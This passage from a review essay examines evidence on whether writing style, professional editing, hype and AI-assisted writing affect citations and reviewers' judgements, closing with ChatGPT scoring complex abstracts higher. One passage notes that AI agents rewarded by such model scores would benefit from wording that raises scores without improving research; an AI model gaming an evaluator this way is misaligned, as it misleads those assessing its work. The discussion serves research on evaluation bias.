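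The explained share is also an unstable measure. It depends on squared errors in raw citation counts, so a few articles with thousands of citations can outweigh the rest. When Boghrati and colleagues added a control for how often other papers had cited the authors, the share explained without function words fell by about half, to 10.0 percent, although a useful control would normally raise it. The gain from adding function words rose to 6.8 points.

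### Whether function words are free of content

The argument that these results isolate style depends on function words being "devoid of content", as the study describes them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) makes the same assumption when it uses 157 function words to test whether writing at a conference on human–computer interaction changed after language models arrived.

The first two rows of the table are evidence against this assumption. Controlling for topic cut the contribution of function words by more than half, from 2.0 points to 0.9, but would hardly have changed it if function words had nothing to do with topic. Boghrati and colleagues point out that the average correlation between function words and a topic was only 0.05. However, there were 80 topics, and if they are roughly independent, correlations of that size add up to about 20 percent of the variation in a typical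 type of function word (80 × 0.05²). *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey of methods for identifying authors by their style, also reports that function word frequencies vary with topic and genre.

The type of research also affects verb tense. Experimenters use the past tense to report what they did ("participants were assigned"), whereas theorists use the present tense to describe a model ("the model implies"). The study controlled for article type only by separating theory pieces from everything else, and it counted articles with mathematical models as "everything else", along with experiments. The controls for journal and topic would separate many of these articles, but not all, since some journals publish both kinds on the same topics. If papers with models are cited more than experiments on the same subject, the present tense will appear to increase citations.

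How often a paper uses "we" also depends on the size of the team and the discipline. *Voices in methodology* describes a study by Hyland of 240 articles, in which authors in fields such as sociology used about 30 personal pronouns per paper, often "I", while those in fields such as engineering used about 10, more often "we". Fanelli and Glänzel (2013) compared several features of papers across disciplines in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, and considered use of the first person the most likely to reflect tradition, convention or journal style. Boghrati and colleagues controlled for the journal and the number of authors, which should remove much of this variation. Studies without such controls are harder to interpret. In *Do Linguistic Style and Readability of Scientific Abstracts affect their Virality?*, the most cited physics and astronomy abstracts used "we" 1.84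 times as often, and the past tense about half as often, as abstracts of papers with no citations, downloads or bookmarks. That comparison group may include many minor items.

Function words can change how strong a claim is, as "may" and "some" did in the invented insomnia abstract. Tense can also do this, since "the exercise shortened the time" describes one trial, while "the exercise shortens the time" is a general claim. Some of the association between the present tense and citations could come from authors whose evidence justifies the general claim. Boghrati and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the ideas' quality.

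Adding the abstract's function words alone explained no significant extra variation, so if the writing does affect readers, the effect does not seem to come from the abstract. This evidence is weak, though, because a 180-word abstract would typically contain only two or three personal pronouns, too few to measure an author's style.

### Abstract, technical and passive writing

Warren, Farmer and colleagues (2021), in *Marketing Ideas*, measured clarity more directly. They analysed 1,640 articles published in three leading marketing journals from 2000 to 2010. They controlled for research method, topic, journal, awards and the rank of the authors' university, among other factors. The percentages below are the changes in Google Scholar citations associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each measure.

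| Measure | Difference in citations |
|---|---|
| Concrete words, by a list of people's ratings | +8% |
| Examples per page | +9% |
| Common words | +14% |
| Sentences in the active voice | +12% |
| Flesch score | −7% (p = 0.06) |

An article one standard deviation above average on all four measures of clarity would have about 50 percent more citations than an average article, but few articles are that clear. If the four measures are independent, an article one standard deviation above average on a combined score would have about 23 percent more. The Flesch readability score had the opposite relationship with citations, so an article could be clearer by these four measures and still rate as harder to read on the Flesch formula.

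The study handles article type better than the one on function words, because it separates experiments, surveys, econometric models, qualitative research and meta-analyses. Its results were also similar for the text before the methods section, where authors have more choice about using the passive voice. Topic is a bigger problem. Boghrati and colleagues object that papers with abstract or technical words often cover different subjects from papers without them, and 11 topic categories can't capture all these differences. An article about coffee shops will contain more concrete words than one about brand equity, even if both are equally clear.

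Another flaw in the measure of common words is that it mostly counts function words rather than jargon. It scores each word by its frequency on the web relative to "the", which scores 1, and averages the scores over the article. A word a hundred times rarer than "the" scores 0.01, so replacing jargon with an ordinary word barely changes the average, whereas one extra "the" adds as much as a hundred such words. Findings based on it also conflict with the result for the social sciences, where more frequent use of "a", "an" and "the" went with fewer citations.

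## Experiments on human readers and natural experiments

Experiments show that better writing can lead experts to rate the same research more highly. In natural experiments, circumstances outside the researchers' control made some papers more visible than others, and the more visible papers got more citations as a result. None of these studies changed a paper's wording at random and then counted its citations.

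### Professional editing of economics papers

*Writing Matters* by Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) reports the most careful experiment on expert judges. They collected 30 papers, none yet accepted by a journal, from 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors together spent about six hours on each paper, concentrating on the title, abstract and introduction. One editor improved the structure, then the other polished the sentences. Their guidelines included using familiar words, keeping nouns close to their verbs, and using fewer abbreviations.

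Thirty economists from Australian universities and research institutions each judged ten papers, five in the original version and five in an edited version, with the versions assigned at random. No economist saw both versions of the same paper. None knew that some papers had been edited, and only six guessed at the end that the study was about writing. All had refereed for journals, and four were journal editors. They spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, so the experiment resembles a conference committee's screening more than full refereeing.

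The table shows how editing changed their judgements, for all the papers and separately for the worse-written and better-written halves. An asterisk marks differences that were not significant at the 5 percent level. Desk rejection means an editor rejects a paper without sending it to referees.

| Judgement | All papers | Worse-written half | Better-written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, in standard deviations | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.12* |
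| Chance of accepting it for a conference | +8.4 points | +11.1 points | +5.8 points* |
| Expected chance of publication in a good journal | +4.1 points | +5.1 points* | +3.0 points* |
| Chance of desk-rejecting it | −5.1 points* | −6.0 points* | −4.2 points* |
| Writing quality, in standard deviations | +0.20* | +0.40 | −0.01* |

Editing raised overall quality by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and the average chance of conference acceptance from 59 percent to about 67 percent. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 30 papers. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 14 percentage points for conference acceptance and from about 0 to 8 for expected publication.

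The economists' ratings don't establish Feld and colleagues' conclusion that editing is particularly useful for badly written papers, though it is plausible. If editing helped both halves equally, a difference between them at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41 percent of the time for overall quality and 35 percent of the time for conference acceptance.

A separate group of 18 writing experts, who judged only the writing, gave clearer results. They rated the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations better overall, with a gain of 1.04 for the worse-written half of the papers and 0.17 for the better-written half. The contrast between the halves is probably exaggerated, because Feld and colleagues used these experts' ratings of the original versions both to divide the papers and to measure the improvement. A paper that happened to get harsh raters for its original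 version would seem both badly written and greatly improved by editing. The economists' ratings don't have this problem because they weren't used to divide the papers.

The editing barely changed the readability scores. The average Flesch–Kincaid grade of the introductions fell from 15.3 to 14.7, the same drop as cutting about 1.5 words from the average sentence. Most of the improvements the writing experts noticed, such as fewer mistakes and key messages that were easier to find, have little or no effect on the score. A study that correlated readability scores with citations could therefore miss much of the benefit of good editing.

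In Armstrong's experiment, by contrast, readers rated the simplified passages lowest. Feld and colleagues argue that their experiment is more reliable because it used professional editors and 30 whole papers, rather than passages from four, and that attitudes to plain language have changed since 1980. Armstrong also simplified the text much further. Feld and colleagues' edited introductions still required almost 15 years of schooling, so they would have sounded like research.

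### Whether the editing changed the substance

If the editors improved the research itself, the experiment would overstate the effect of presentation, so Feld and colleagues chose editors with no training in economics and told them to leave the content alone. The students checked that the edited versions kept the original meaning, and the research team confirmed that the students had not altered the content either. Nobody added or removed names and affiliations. The edited versions are therefore very unlikely to contain new data, methods or results.

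Changes in the strength of the claims are harder to rule out. The guideline included "Remove hedging", such as "fairly" and "I would argue", although it allowed qualifications that prevent misunderstanding. Deleting "I would argue" usually changes nothing, but deleting "fairly" from "fairly robust" makes the claim stronger. No independent economist compared the strength of the claims in the two versions.

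The editors also made sure that each abstract contained the research question, the method and the main findings. If a student's abstract had left out the main finding, the edited version gave readers more information. This is still a change in presentation, since the finding was already in the paper, but someone who spends less than five minutes on a paper might otherwise miss it. Part of the gain may therefore come from putting important information where readers look, rather than from more elegant sentences. The experiment tested all the edits together, so it can't show which ones mattered.

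The editors also did not make the papers more promotional. The guideline used "We are the first to introduce a novel method" as an example of wasted words, because "first" and "novel" make the same point. The economists still preferred the edited papers, so wording can impress experts without hype.

### One word in one sentence

Boghrati and colleagues found that much smaller changes also affected readers. They ran two experiments to test their explanations for the correlations between function words and citations. In the first, 185 people recruited online read one sentence announcing a cheaper way to produce clean energy. The sentence began with either "We reveal" or "Results reveal". People who read "We reveal" rated the research as more important (6.15 out of 7, versus 5.76) and expected it to have more impact (5.97 versus 5.39). They also rated the author as more knowledgeable.

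In the second experiment, 234 people read that a drug "has achieved" or "had achieved" a 15 percent reduction in cancer cells. They rated the present-tense version 5.97 for importance and 5.69 for impact, compared with 5.60 and 5.20 for the past-tense version. Another experiment with "lowers" and "lowered" had similar results.

These differences are about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, larger than the effect that six hours of professional editing had on the economists. This is probably because the participants had only an 11-word text to judge, so a single word mattered more. In a real paper, "we" is a tiny part of the text and readers can also judge the data and methods, so its effect is probably much smaller.

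The tense experiments also changed the meaning. "Had achieved" suggests that the drug's success is over or was later undone. Participants rated the past-tense finding as less current, and Boghrati and colleagues see this as the reason for its lower scores. But readers would respond the same way if they took the two sentences to mean different things. The comparison of "We" with "Results" comes closer to changing only the presentation, but it used only one sentence, and the participants were not choosing papers to cite.

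### Abstracts by researchers and by GPT-4o

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested longer texts by setting up an imaginary computer science conference. They chose 45 papers published in 2024 and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write a new abstract for each from passages of the paper. Then 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts, either all published originals or all written by GPT-4o. Only some editors knew which kind they had. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted their work. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, did not know where the abstracts came from.

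| Abstract before editing | Accepted, editor not told the source | Accepted, editor told the source |
|---|---|---|
| Published original | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| Written by GPT-4o | 70.6% | 77.3% |

None of these differences was significant. The closest was for editors who were told that GPT-4o had written the abstract, where acceptance was about 7 percentage points higher (p = 0.08). With the two columns combined, acceptance was 73.3 percent for the originals and 73.9 percent for GPT-4o's abstracts, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. A large advantage for either source is therefore unlikely, but a difference of a few points is possible.

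GPT-4o's abstracts did seem easier to read. After editing, editors who didn't know the source rated the readability of the unedited abstracts. GPT-4o's averaged 73 out of 100 and the originals 68. This advantage did not lead to more acceptances, perhaps because the editing removed it. Editors changed about 63 more characters in the originals than in GPT-4o's abstracts. Abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted, but Hazra and colleagues did not assign the amount of editing at random, so careful editors may have made both more changes and better ones.

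The measure of acceptance is a weakness. Reviewers saw each edited abstract next to the published one and moved a slider that started at 50, meaning the two were equally good. Any score above 50 counted as acceptance. Taken literally, the results mean that reviewers preferred almost three quarters of the edited abstracts to the ones in leading conference papers. Many reviewers probably moved the slider up just to indicate that an abstract was adequate. They could also see the original, so the experiment tested how well an abstract summarises known content rather than whether it would attract someone who had never heard of the paper.

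### Longer abstracts and added hype

*Readers' Attention of Shorter Versus Longer Abstracts of Systematic Reviews*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a trial of abstract length designed by researchers at the University of Oldenburg. Abstract length correlates with citations more consistently than readability does. The trial enrolled 1,941 researchers who had recently published a systematic review, a structured summary of all the studies on a question. Each received either the 771-word or the 277-word abstract of the same review of kidney stone treatments, which had appeared in two journals with different abstracts. The main outcome was readers' attention, and participants also rated how informative, accurate, attractive and concise the abstract was.

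Helbach (2025), in *Reporting von systematischen Reviews*, a dissertation on how systematic reviews are reported, concludes that 250 to 300 words seem to be enough for an informative abstract. This leaves open whether longer abstracts bring more citations. If they help mainly by containing more search terms, as Weinberger and colleagues suggested, a trial that sends the abstract directly to its readers cannot detect the benefit. The longer abstract also has room for more information, so the trial may compare content as well as wording.

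Millar and Budgell tested whether hype, which correlates with citations in nearly all the large samples, changes how readers rate an abstract. They chose four abstracts without hype from leading journals on spinal care and wrote promotional versions by adding six common expressions, such as "carefully designed" and "convincing evidence". Chiropractic students used 10-point scales to rate each abstract's rigour and novelty, the researchers' competence, and their own likelihood of using the findings in practice. By January 2025, 36 students had taken part. The estimated effect of hype was 0.067 points, which was not significant.

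A trial this small could easily miss an effect that matters. If each student rated two abstracts of each kind, there were 72 ratings of hyped abstracts and 72 of original ones on each criterion. The trial would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation, or about a third of one if half the variation in ratings came from differences between students and between abstracts, which the model adjusts for. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 0.7 to 0.9 points on the 10-point scale. The trial would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size that Feld and colleagues found for editing, 60 to 80 percent of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 100 to 200 students.

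The effect of hype on novelty ratings may also have been larger than the single figure of 0.067 points. The model allowed the effect of hype to differ between criteria, and the additional effect for novelty was 0.517 points. If 0.067 is the effect for a baseline criterion, as is usual in such models, hype raised novelty ratings by an estimated 0.58 points. That estimate could be due to chance, but many effects that researchers would care about are no larger. The trial is weak evidence against a large effect of hype on students, and it can't rule out a modest one. Experienced referees might also react differently from students.

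### The same paper in two journals

Better ratings from referees and editors could increase citations by getting a paper into a more visible journal. In *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, Larivière and Gingras (2009) tested whether publication in a more visible journal increases citations by looking for papers that had appeared in two journals. The Matthew effect is the tendency for those who already have recognition to receive more of it. Larivière and Gingras found 4,532 pairs in journals with different impact factors. If the two papers in a pair are identical, neither the research nor the writing can explain a difference in their citations.

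The copy in the journal with the higher impact factor averaged 11.9 citations and the other copy 6.3. Some of that gap came from pairs whose journals belonged to different fields. With field-normalised citation rates, the averages were 1.04 and 0.63, a difference of about 65 percent. The copy in the higher-impact journal had more citations in 44 percent of pairs and fewer in 22 percent. The rest were ties, mostly because nobody had cited either copy. In physics the copies averaged 10.0 and 3.6 citations, but in mathematics the averages were almost equal.

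These figures may overstate how much a better journal helps a normal paper, because researchers can choose which of the two copies to cite. Suppose 18 researchers cite the work and 12 of them choose the copy in the better-known journal. That copy gets twice as many citations as the other, even if its journal attracted no additional readers. A paper published only once would get all 18 citations in either journal.

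The papers in a pair may not be identical either. Larivière and Gingras matched them by title, first author and number of references, without comparing the full texts, and they acknowledge that this produces some false matches. They also report, in *On the prevalence and scientific impact of duplicate publications* (2009), that only about one paper in 2,000 is a duplicate and that most duplicates appear in journals with below-average impact factors for their field. The doubling therefore comes mostly from comparing journals with modest impact factors. Traag's much larger multipliers for *Nature* came from comparing preprints with their published versions, a method that avoids competition between two journals.

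### First place in a weekly email

A paper's position in a list can also change its visibility without changing its text. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) studied emails from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates economics papers before journals publish them. Every Monday, the NBER sent a list of about 20 new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. The order depended on when staff finished their administrative checks, and it had no significant relation to signs of quality such as a highly cited author.

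Feenberg and colleagues reported that papers at the top of the list had 33 percent more views, 29 percent more downloads and 27 percent more citations than others from the same week. These figures are coefficients from a logarithmic model, treated as percentages. Exact conversion gives 39, 34 and 31 percent. The estimate for citations is based on only 104 weekly lists, and its confidence interval runs from about 1 to 69 percent. Attention therefore seems to cause citations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

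Further down the list, more attention did not clearly bring more citations. Downloads fell by about 1 percent with each place, while citations did not fall. The last paper had about 25 percent more downloads than its place in the list would predict, but only about 5 percent more citations, and the increase in citations was not significant. Some people may download papers they have no use for in their own research. The download and citation figures also cover partly different years, so the comparison is rough.

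Feenberg and colleagues think the pattern best fits skimming, where busy subscribers look at the first few papers and stop. A paper at the top then gains readers who would have been interested in it anyway but would not have scrolled far enough to see it. A catchy title might instead attract curious people who never write about the subject. The same increase in views could then produce fewer citations, so the effect of list position is not a reliable estimate of the effect of a better title. Feenberg and colleagues did not include wording in their model, but they mention Yogatama and colleagues (2011), who found that features of the text improved predictions of how often people downloaded NBER papers.

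### From better ratings to more citations

Combining the editing experiment with the duplicate papers gives a rough estimate of how much editing would increase citations. The economists put the chance of publication in a good journal at 33.1 percent for the original papers and 37.2 percent for the edited ones. If a good journal doubles a paper's citations, editing would increase the average number by about 3 percent (1.372 ÷ 1.331 = 1.03). If a good journal multiplies citations by six, the low end of Traag's range for *Nature*, the increase would be about 8 percent. These figures assume that the economists' guesses match what journals would do, and the confidence interval for the difference between the original and edited papers reaches almost to zero. They also leave out any direct effect of clearer writing on people who might cite the paper.

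Ratings are a poor guide to that direct effect. The economists were given the papers and had to offer an opinion, whereas a researcher writing a paper first has to find something to cite. Researchers also cite papers for reasons unrelated to how highly they rate them, such as sharing a dataset or disagreeing with the result. Clearer writing could improve a paper's ratings without making it easier to find, while the right search terms in a title could help researchers find the paper even if its ratings stayed the same.

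A trial that randomised wording and counted citations would avoid these problems, but it would have to be large. If citations follow the lognormal distribution described at the start, with a variance parameter of 1.3, detecting a 10 percent difference with 80 percent probability would take about 4,500 papers, half of them edited. Detecting a 5 percent difference would take about 17,000. At six hours per paper, the smaller trial would need about 13,500 hours of professional editing, and the researchers would then have to wait years for the citations.

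An experiment that showed different readers different versions of the same title or abstract would need far fewer papers and could measure clicks and downloads within days. Citations would be harder to attribute to one version, because a researcher who cites the paper may have seen several versions or heard about it from a colleague.

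## What AI-assisted writing has done to the link between style and success

Polishing a paper's English used to take fluency, time or a paid editor. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could do it in minutes, whatever the quality of the research.

AI tools let careless researchers produce polished writing too, so papers written since those tools spread can help show why polished writing went with success. The link should weaken if polish was only a sign of careful research, and survive if the wording itself helps or persuades readers.

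AI-assisted writing spread quickly in biomedical research. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, tracked word frequencies in more than 15 million abstracts. They estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts, and on 40 percent in some groups of papers. A follow-up study of the full text of 1.19 million papers reached the conclusion in its title, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

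Both studies use marker words, which language models overuse, to estimate the minimum share of papers that are AI-assisted. Suppose a marker word used to occur in 40 percent of papers and now occurs in 70 percent. If every AI-assisted paper contains the word and other papers still use it at the old rate, half of all papers are AI-assisted, because (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. If some AI-assisted papers lack the word, the share is higher.

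AI assistance may also change how strongly authors state their claims. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) compared abstracts from engineering journals with the trend before ChatGPT. AI marker words were 82 percent more common than the trend predicted. Emphatic words such as "clearly" were 20 percent more common, and words that soften a claim, such as "may", were 13 percent less common. Comparisons between AI-assisted papers and others can therefore mix differences in presentation with differences in substance.

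### The reversal in three preprint archives

The main evidence that the link between style and success has changed comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

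To identify AI-assisted papers, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how the word frequencies changed. They then classified a later abstract as AI-assisted if its word frequencies were close enough to those of the rewritten abstracts. They measured complexity by reversing the sign of the Flesch score, so longer words and sentences counted as more complex. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

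In all three archives, AI-assisted abstracts were more complex than the others. Greater complexity was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. This reversal remained when Kusumegi and colleagues controlled for field and month, and when they measured syllables per word or promotional language instead.

Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of quality, since a preprint from January 2023 had 17 months to get published and one from May 2024 had just a month. But the same pattern appeared in referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Those scores cover rejected papers too and don't depend on how long publication takes.

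In Feld and colleagues' editing experiment, economists preferred the edited papers, which were slightly simpler. Kusumegi and colleagues cite the experiment as earlier evidence that complex writing goes with scientific merit, but it suggests the opposite. The correlation between complexity and merit in the preprints is better evidence for that link, though it could partly reflect differences in topic within each field.

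### Why cheap polish weakens a signal

Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the result to the loss of a signal. Precise, sophisticated prose used to take effort and a command of the subject, so editors and referees could treat it as a rough sign of good research. It becomes a less reliable sign when producing it no longer takes that effort.

| | Strong papers with polished prose | Weak papers with polished prose | Chance that a polished paper is strong |
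|---|---|---|---|
| Polish is costly | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Polish is cheap for everyone | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Authors of weak papers use AI more | 60% | 80% | 43% |

In the second row, a referee learns almost nothing from a paper's polish. An unpolished paper is now more likely to be weak (67 percent, up from 64 percent), but few papers are unpolished.

If AI only made polished writing easier to produce, the correlation between style and quality would disappear. For it to reverse, as in the third row, weak papers must have more of the style than strong ones. This could happen if authors with weak results let AI write more of the paper, since more AI writing usually means longer words. Complex writing in AI-assisted papers would then partly reflect how much of the text came from AI. Consistent with this, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025)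 found that rejected ICLR papers tended to contain more AI-modified text than accepted ones.

Authors may also spend less time on each paper. After their first AI-assisted preprint, authors posted 36 percent more preprints on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN than similar authors who did not use AI.

In *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, co-author Mathijs de Vaan warns that complex AI prose can make mediocre science look good. The reversal suggests that this often fails. If complex prose impressed referees by itself, as Armstrong's prestige hypothesis implies, it should have helped AI-assisted papers too. It may have helped a little, if the most complex AI-assisted papers were so weak that they would have done even worse in plain prose. But the simplest reading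 is that complex prose went with publication before AI mainly because of the research or topics behind it.

### Submissions to a management journal

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, a journal they help edit, from January 2021 to February 2026. The submissions include papers the journal rejected. The researchers used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to score each abstract from 0 (human-written) to 100 percent (AI-generated). The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release and gives readability as the Flesch score in standard deviations from the average.

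| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | +0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

Papers with heavy AI writing did much worse, while those with light AI writing did at least as well as papers with little or none. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors at the time probably didn't recognise the text as AI-generated, and conclude that the editors were reacting to weaker research.

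Much of the gap comes from who uses AI. Teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language were among the most likely to use it, and editors rejected their papers without review far more often, whether or not they used AI. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author, the AI score was no longer significantly related to editors' decisions. This suggests that AI writing in itself didn't do much harm, although the comparison uses only authors with several submissions and could miss a moderate effect.

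Readability remained significant in comparisons of submissions by the same author. Across all submissions, with controls, abstracts one standard deviation easier to read had a rejection rate at this stage about 2 percentage points lower. This is the opposite of the pattern among human-written preprints, where complex abstracts did better, and closer to the result of the editing experiment. It suggests that clear writing can still help now that AI has made polished prose easy to produce.

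However, a lower Flesch score doesn't mean AI made the papers harder to understand. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, AI-modified texts used longer, more complex words, yet 20 experts in a pilot study generally rated AI-improved texts as more understandable and exciting.

### Citations of AI-assisted papers

AI-assisted papers do better in studies of citations than in studies of selection. McCreery and Naser's 2026 study of 1.17 million engineering papers found that AI-assisted writing was associated with more citations, though in a sample that large, even a tiny advantage would be statistically significant. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) lists the study among the sources for a set of marker words.

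The association is also hard to attribute to the writing. Liang et al. (2025) found more AI-modified text in crowded research areas and among first authors who post preprints often. A paper in a crowded area has more researchers who might cite it, and prolific authors can cite their own work in more later papers. Researchers who write with AI may also use it for coding or analysis, which could improve the research.

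AI-assisted writing is also hard to detect, in engineering and elsewhere. Naser found that the use of marker words in grants from the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation had fallen well below its 2024–2025 peaks by 2026, while their use in NIH grants kept rising. One possible reason for the decline is that newer models use fewer of these words. If so, a count of marker words would put many recent AI-assisted papers in the comparison group. Engineering papers written with ChatGPT also had at most about three years to collect citations before the study appeared.

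In health informatics, AI-assisted papers had no clear citation advantage. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 69,209 articles in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*. They used a version of SciBERT trained on human-written and AI-rewritten abstracts to identify AI-assisted papers among those published after ChatGPT's release. These papers did no worse than the others in citations within 24 months, and their journals had higher impact factors on average. Counting citations over a fixed period avoids penalising newer papers, but it limits the comparison to papers from the first years of ChatGPT.

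Feng and colleagues compared the groups without adjusting for differences that could hide an effect in either direction. AI-assisted papers more often had first authors from countries where English is not the main language, who may be cited less for other reasons. They also had longer reference lists and appeared in more highly cited journals, which would tend to raise their citation counts. Classification errors would also make the groups look more alike than they are, so similar citation counts are weak evidence that AI assistance makes no difference.

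In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for more factors. They studied 144,930 papers from PLOS and Nature Portfolio journals and flagged a paper as AI-assisted if it scored higher than 95 percent of the publisher's papers from before ChatGPT. They then matched each flagged paper with an unflagged one from the same journal and discipline whose authors had similar records. The table shows average citations in the first year, converted back from logarithms.

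| Publisher | Pairs | Flagged papers | Unflagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS | 11,888 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Nature Portfolio | 1,581 | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The percentage differences are sizeable, but they amount to less than one citation per paper. One year is also so short that the result may mainly reflect fast-moving topics. The matching used broad disciplines, so a paper on a fashionable method could be paired with one on a subject that gets little attention.

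The threshold will flag some papers written without AI. If 5 percent of human-written papers still exceed it, as they did before ChatGPT, up to 16 percent of the flagged PLOS papers and up to 43 percent of the flagged Nature Portfolio papers had no AI assistance. These errors would usually make a real difference look smaller, which may be one reason the gap is smaller in the Nature Portfolio. But they could also create a false difference if the detector responds to a style that was already associated with citations.

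Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?*, studied computer science articles from 2021 to 2025 with Binoculars, a detector based on how easily language models can predict a text. By their main estimate, articles that scored one standard deviation more AI-like had about 4 percent more citations. The association existed before ChatGPT's release, when the score must have mostly measured differences in human style or topic. The average score changed by only about a fifteenth of a standard deviation after the release, so most of its variation still has little to do with ChatGPT.

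Cheng, Shi and colleagues, in *The Use of Large Language Models and Their Association With Enhanced Impact*, ran the same detector on 45,129 preprints. They found no significant correlation between its scores and citations before ChatGPT, and a correlation of 0.019 afterwards. On the scale used earlier for readability, that would be about 2 percent more citations per standard deviation. They conclude that AI use may enhance a paper's impact, but such a small correlation is weak evidence for that.

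### Whether an advantage shrinks as it spreads

Like the advantage from promotional language, any citation advantage from polished wording may be relative and shrink as more authors polish their wording. The best reason to expect this is that every citation a paper receives is a reference in another paper, so better writing across a whole field can't raise the field's average citations per paper unless reference lists grow or papers in other fields cite it more. Cokyasar found that the length of reference lists in engineering stayed within 4 percent of its earlier trend after ChatGPT's release, while the wording changed a great deal.

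The reversal in the preprint archives also supports the idea, because complexity and promotional language stopped being signs of success in the papers where AI had made them easy to produce. Hazra and colleagues' randomised trial gives it limited support, because GPT-4o's abstracts did about as well with reviewers as published ones. The shrinking link between hype and citations in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* is also consistent with it, but that decline began long before ChatGPT and must have other causes.

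The citation studies mostly suggest instead that the advantage grew as AI writing became common. Cheng and colleagues found an association only after ChatGPT's release, and Khan and colleagues found one that grew stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the percentage gap was larger at PLOS, where 24 percent of recent papers were flagged, than in the Nature Portfolio, where 11 percent were. If AI writing had reduced the advantage, the gap should have been smaller at PLOS, although the two publishers differ in many other ways.

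These results could reflect an early advantage that AI users had over other researchers. They could also mean that AI makes papers easier to understand, a benefit that could last even as other papers become clearer. To test these explanations, researchers could compare first-year citations for papers written with and without AI, separately for 2023, 2024, 2025 and later, within the same journals and narrow topics. If the advantage is relative, the gap should shrink as more researchers use AI, provided that AI-text detectors keep up with new models.

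## How AI evaluators respond to wording

Citations take years to accumulate, but a language model can score a paper within seconds. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* reports that scores from several models match experts' judgements more closely than citation counts do. Universities may therefore begin to use these scores to assess research, and developers could use them instead of citations to reward AI agents that write papers. An agent would then benefit from any wording that raised its papers' scores, even if that wording did not lead to more citations.

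AI models also affect citations by helping researchers choose what to read and cite. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) describes tools such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Elicit as rapidly becoming a primary way of finding academic literature.

### Complex abstracts and ChatGPT's scores

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* covers 99,277 articles from the UK's 2021 research assessment, in which experts gave each article one to four stars. Three versions of ChatGPT (4o, 4o mini and 5 mini) scored them on the same scale from their titles and abstracts. The official scores for individual articles no longer exist, so most of the analysis uses the average score of the department that submitted each article. For a sample of 500 articles in each of six health and life science subjects,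 the "expert" score is instead an estimate by Mike Thelwall, one of the study's two authors.

The table shows how strongly the scores in this sample correlated with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level of the abstract. A positive number means that abstracts that were harder to read tended to get higher scores.

| Subject | ChatGPT's score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.329 | 0.124 |
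| Public health | 0.218 | 0.037 |
| Allied health professions | 0.291 | 0.072 |
| Psychology | 0.294 | 0.137 |
| Biological sciences | 0.058 | 0.019 |
| Agriculture | 0.342 | 0.168 |

The study's text labels the figures for the first four subjects as grade level, but its tables label all the figures above as syllables per word and give different, mostly lower figures for grade level. The text is almost certainly right. In public health, sentence length correlated with ChatGPT's scores at 0.233, and the two disputed correlations are 0.218 and 0.056. Grade level is a weighted sum of sentence length and syllables per word, so it should not correlate much more weakly than both of them. It would if its correlation were 0.056, so that figure must belong to syllables per word.

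The departmental averages show a similar pattern. Harder-to-read abstracts had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 subjects and lower scores in one. They had higher expert scores in nine subjects and lower scores in six, including education, politics and several humanities subjects.

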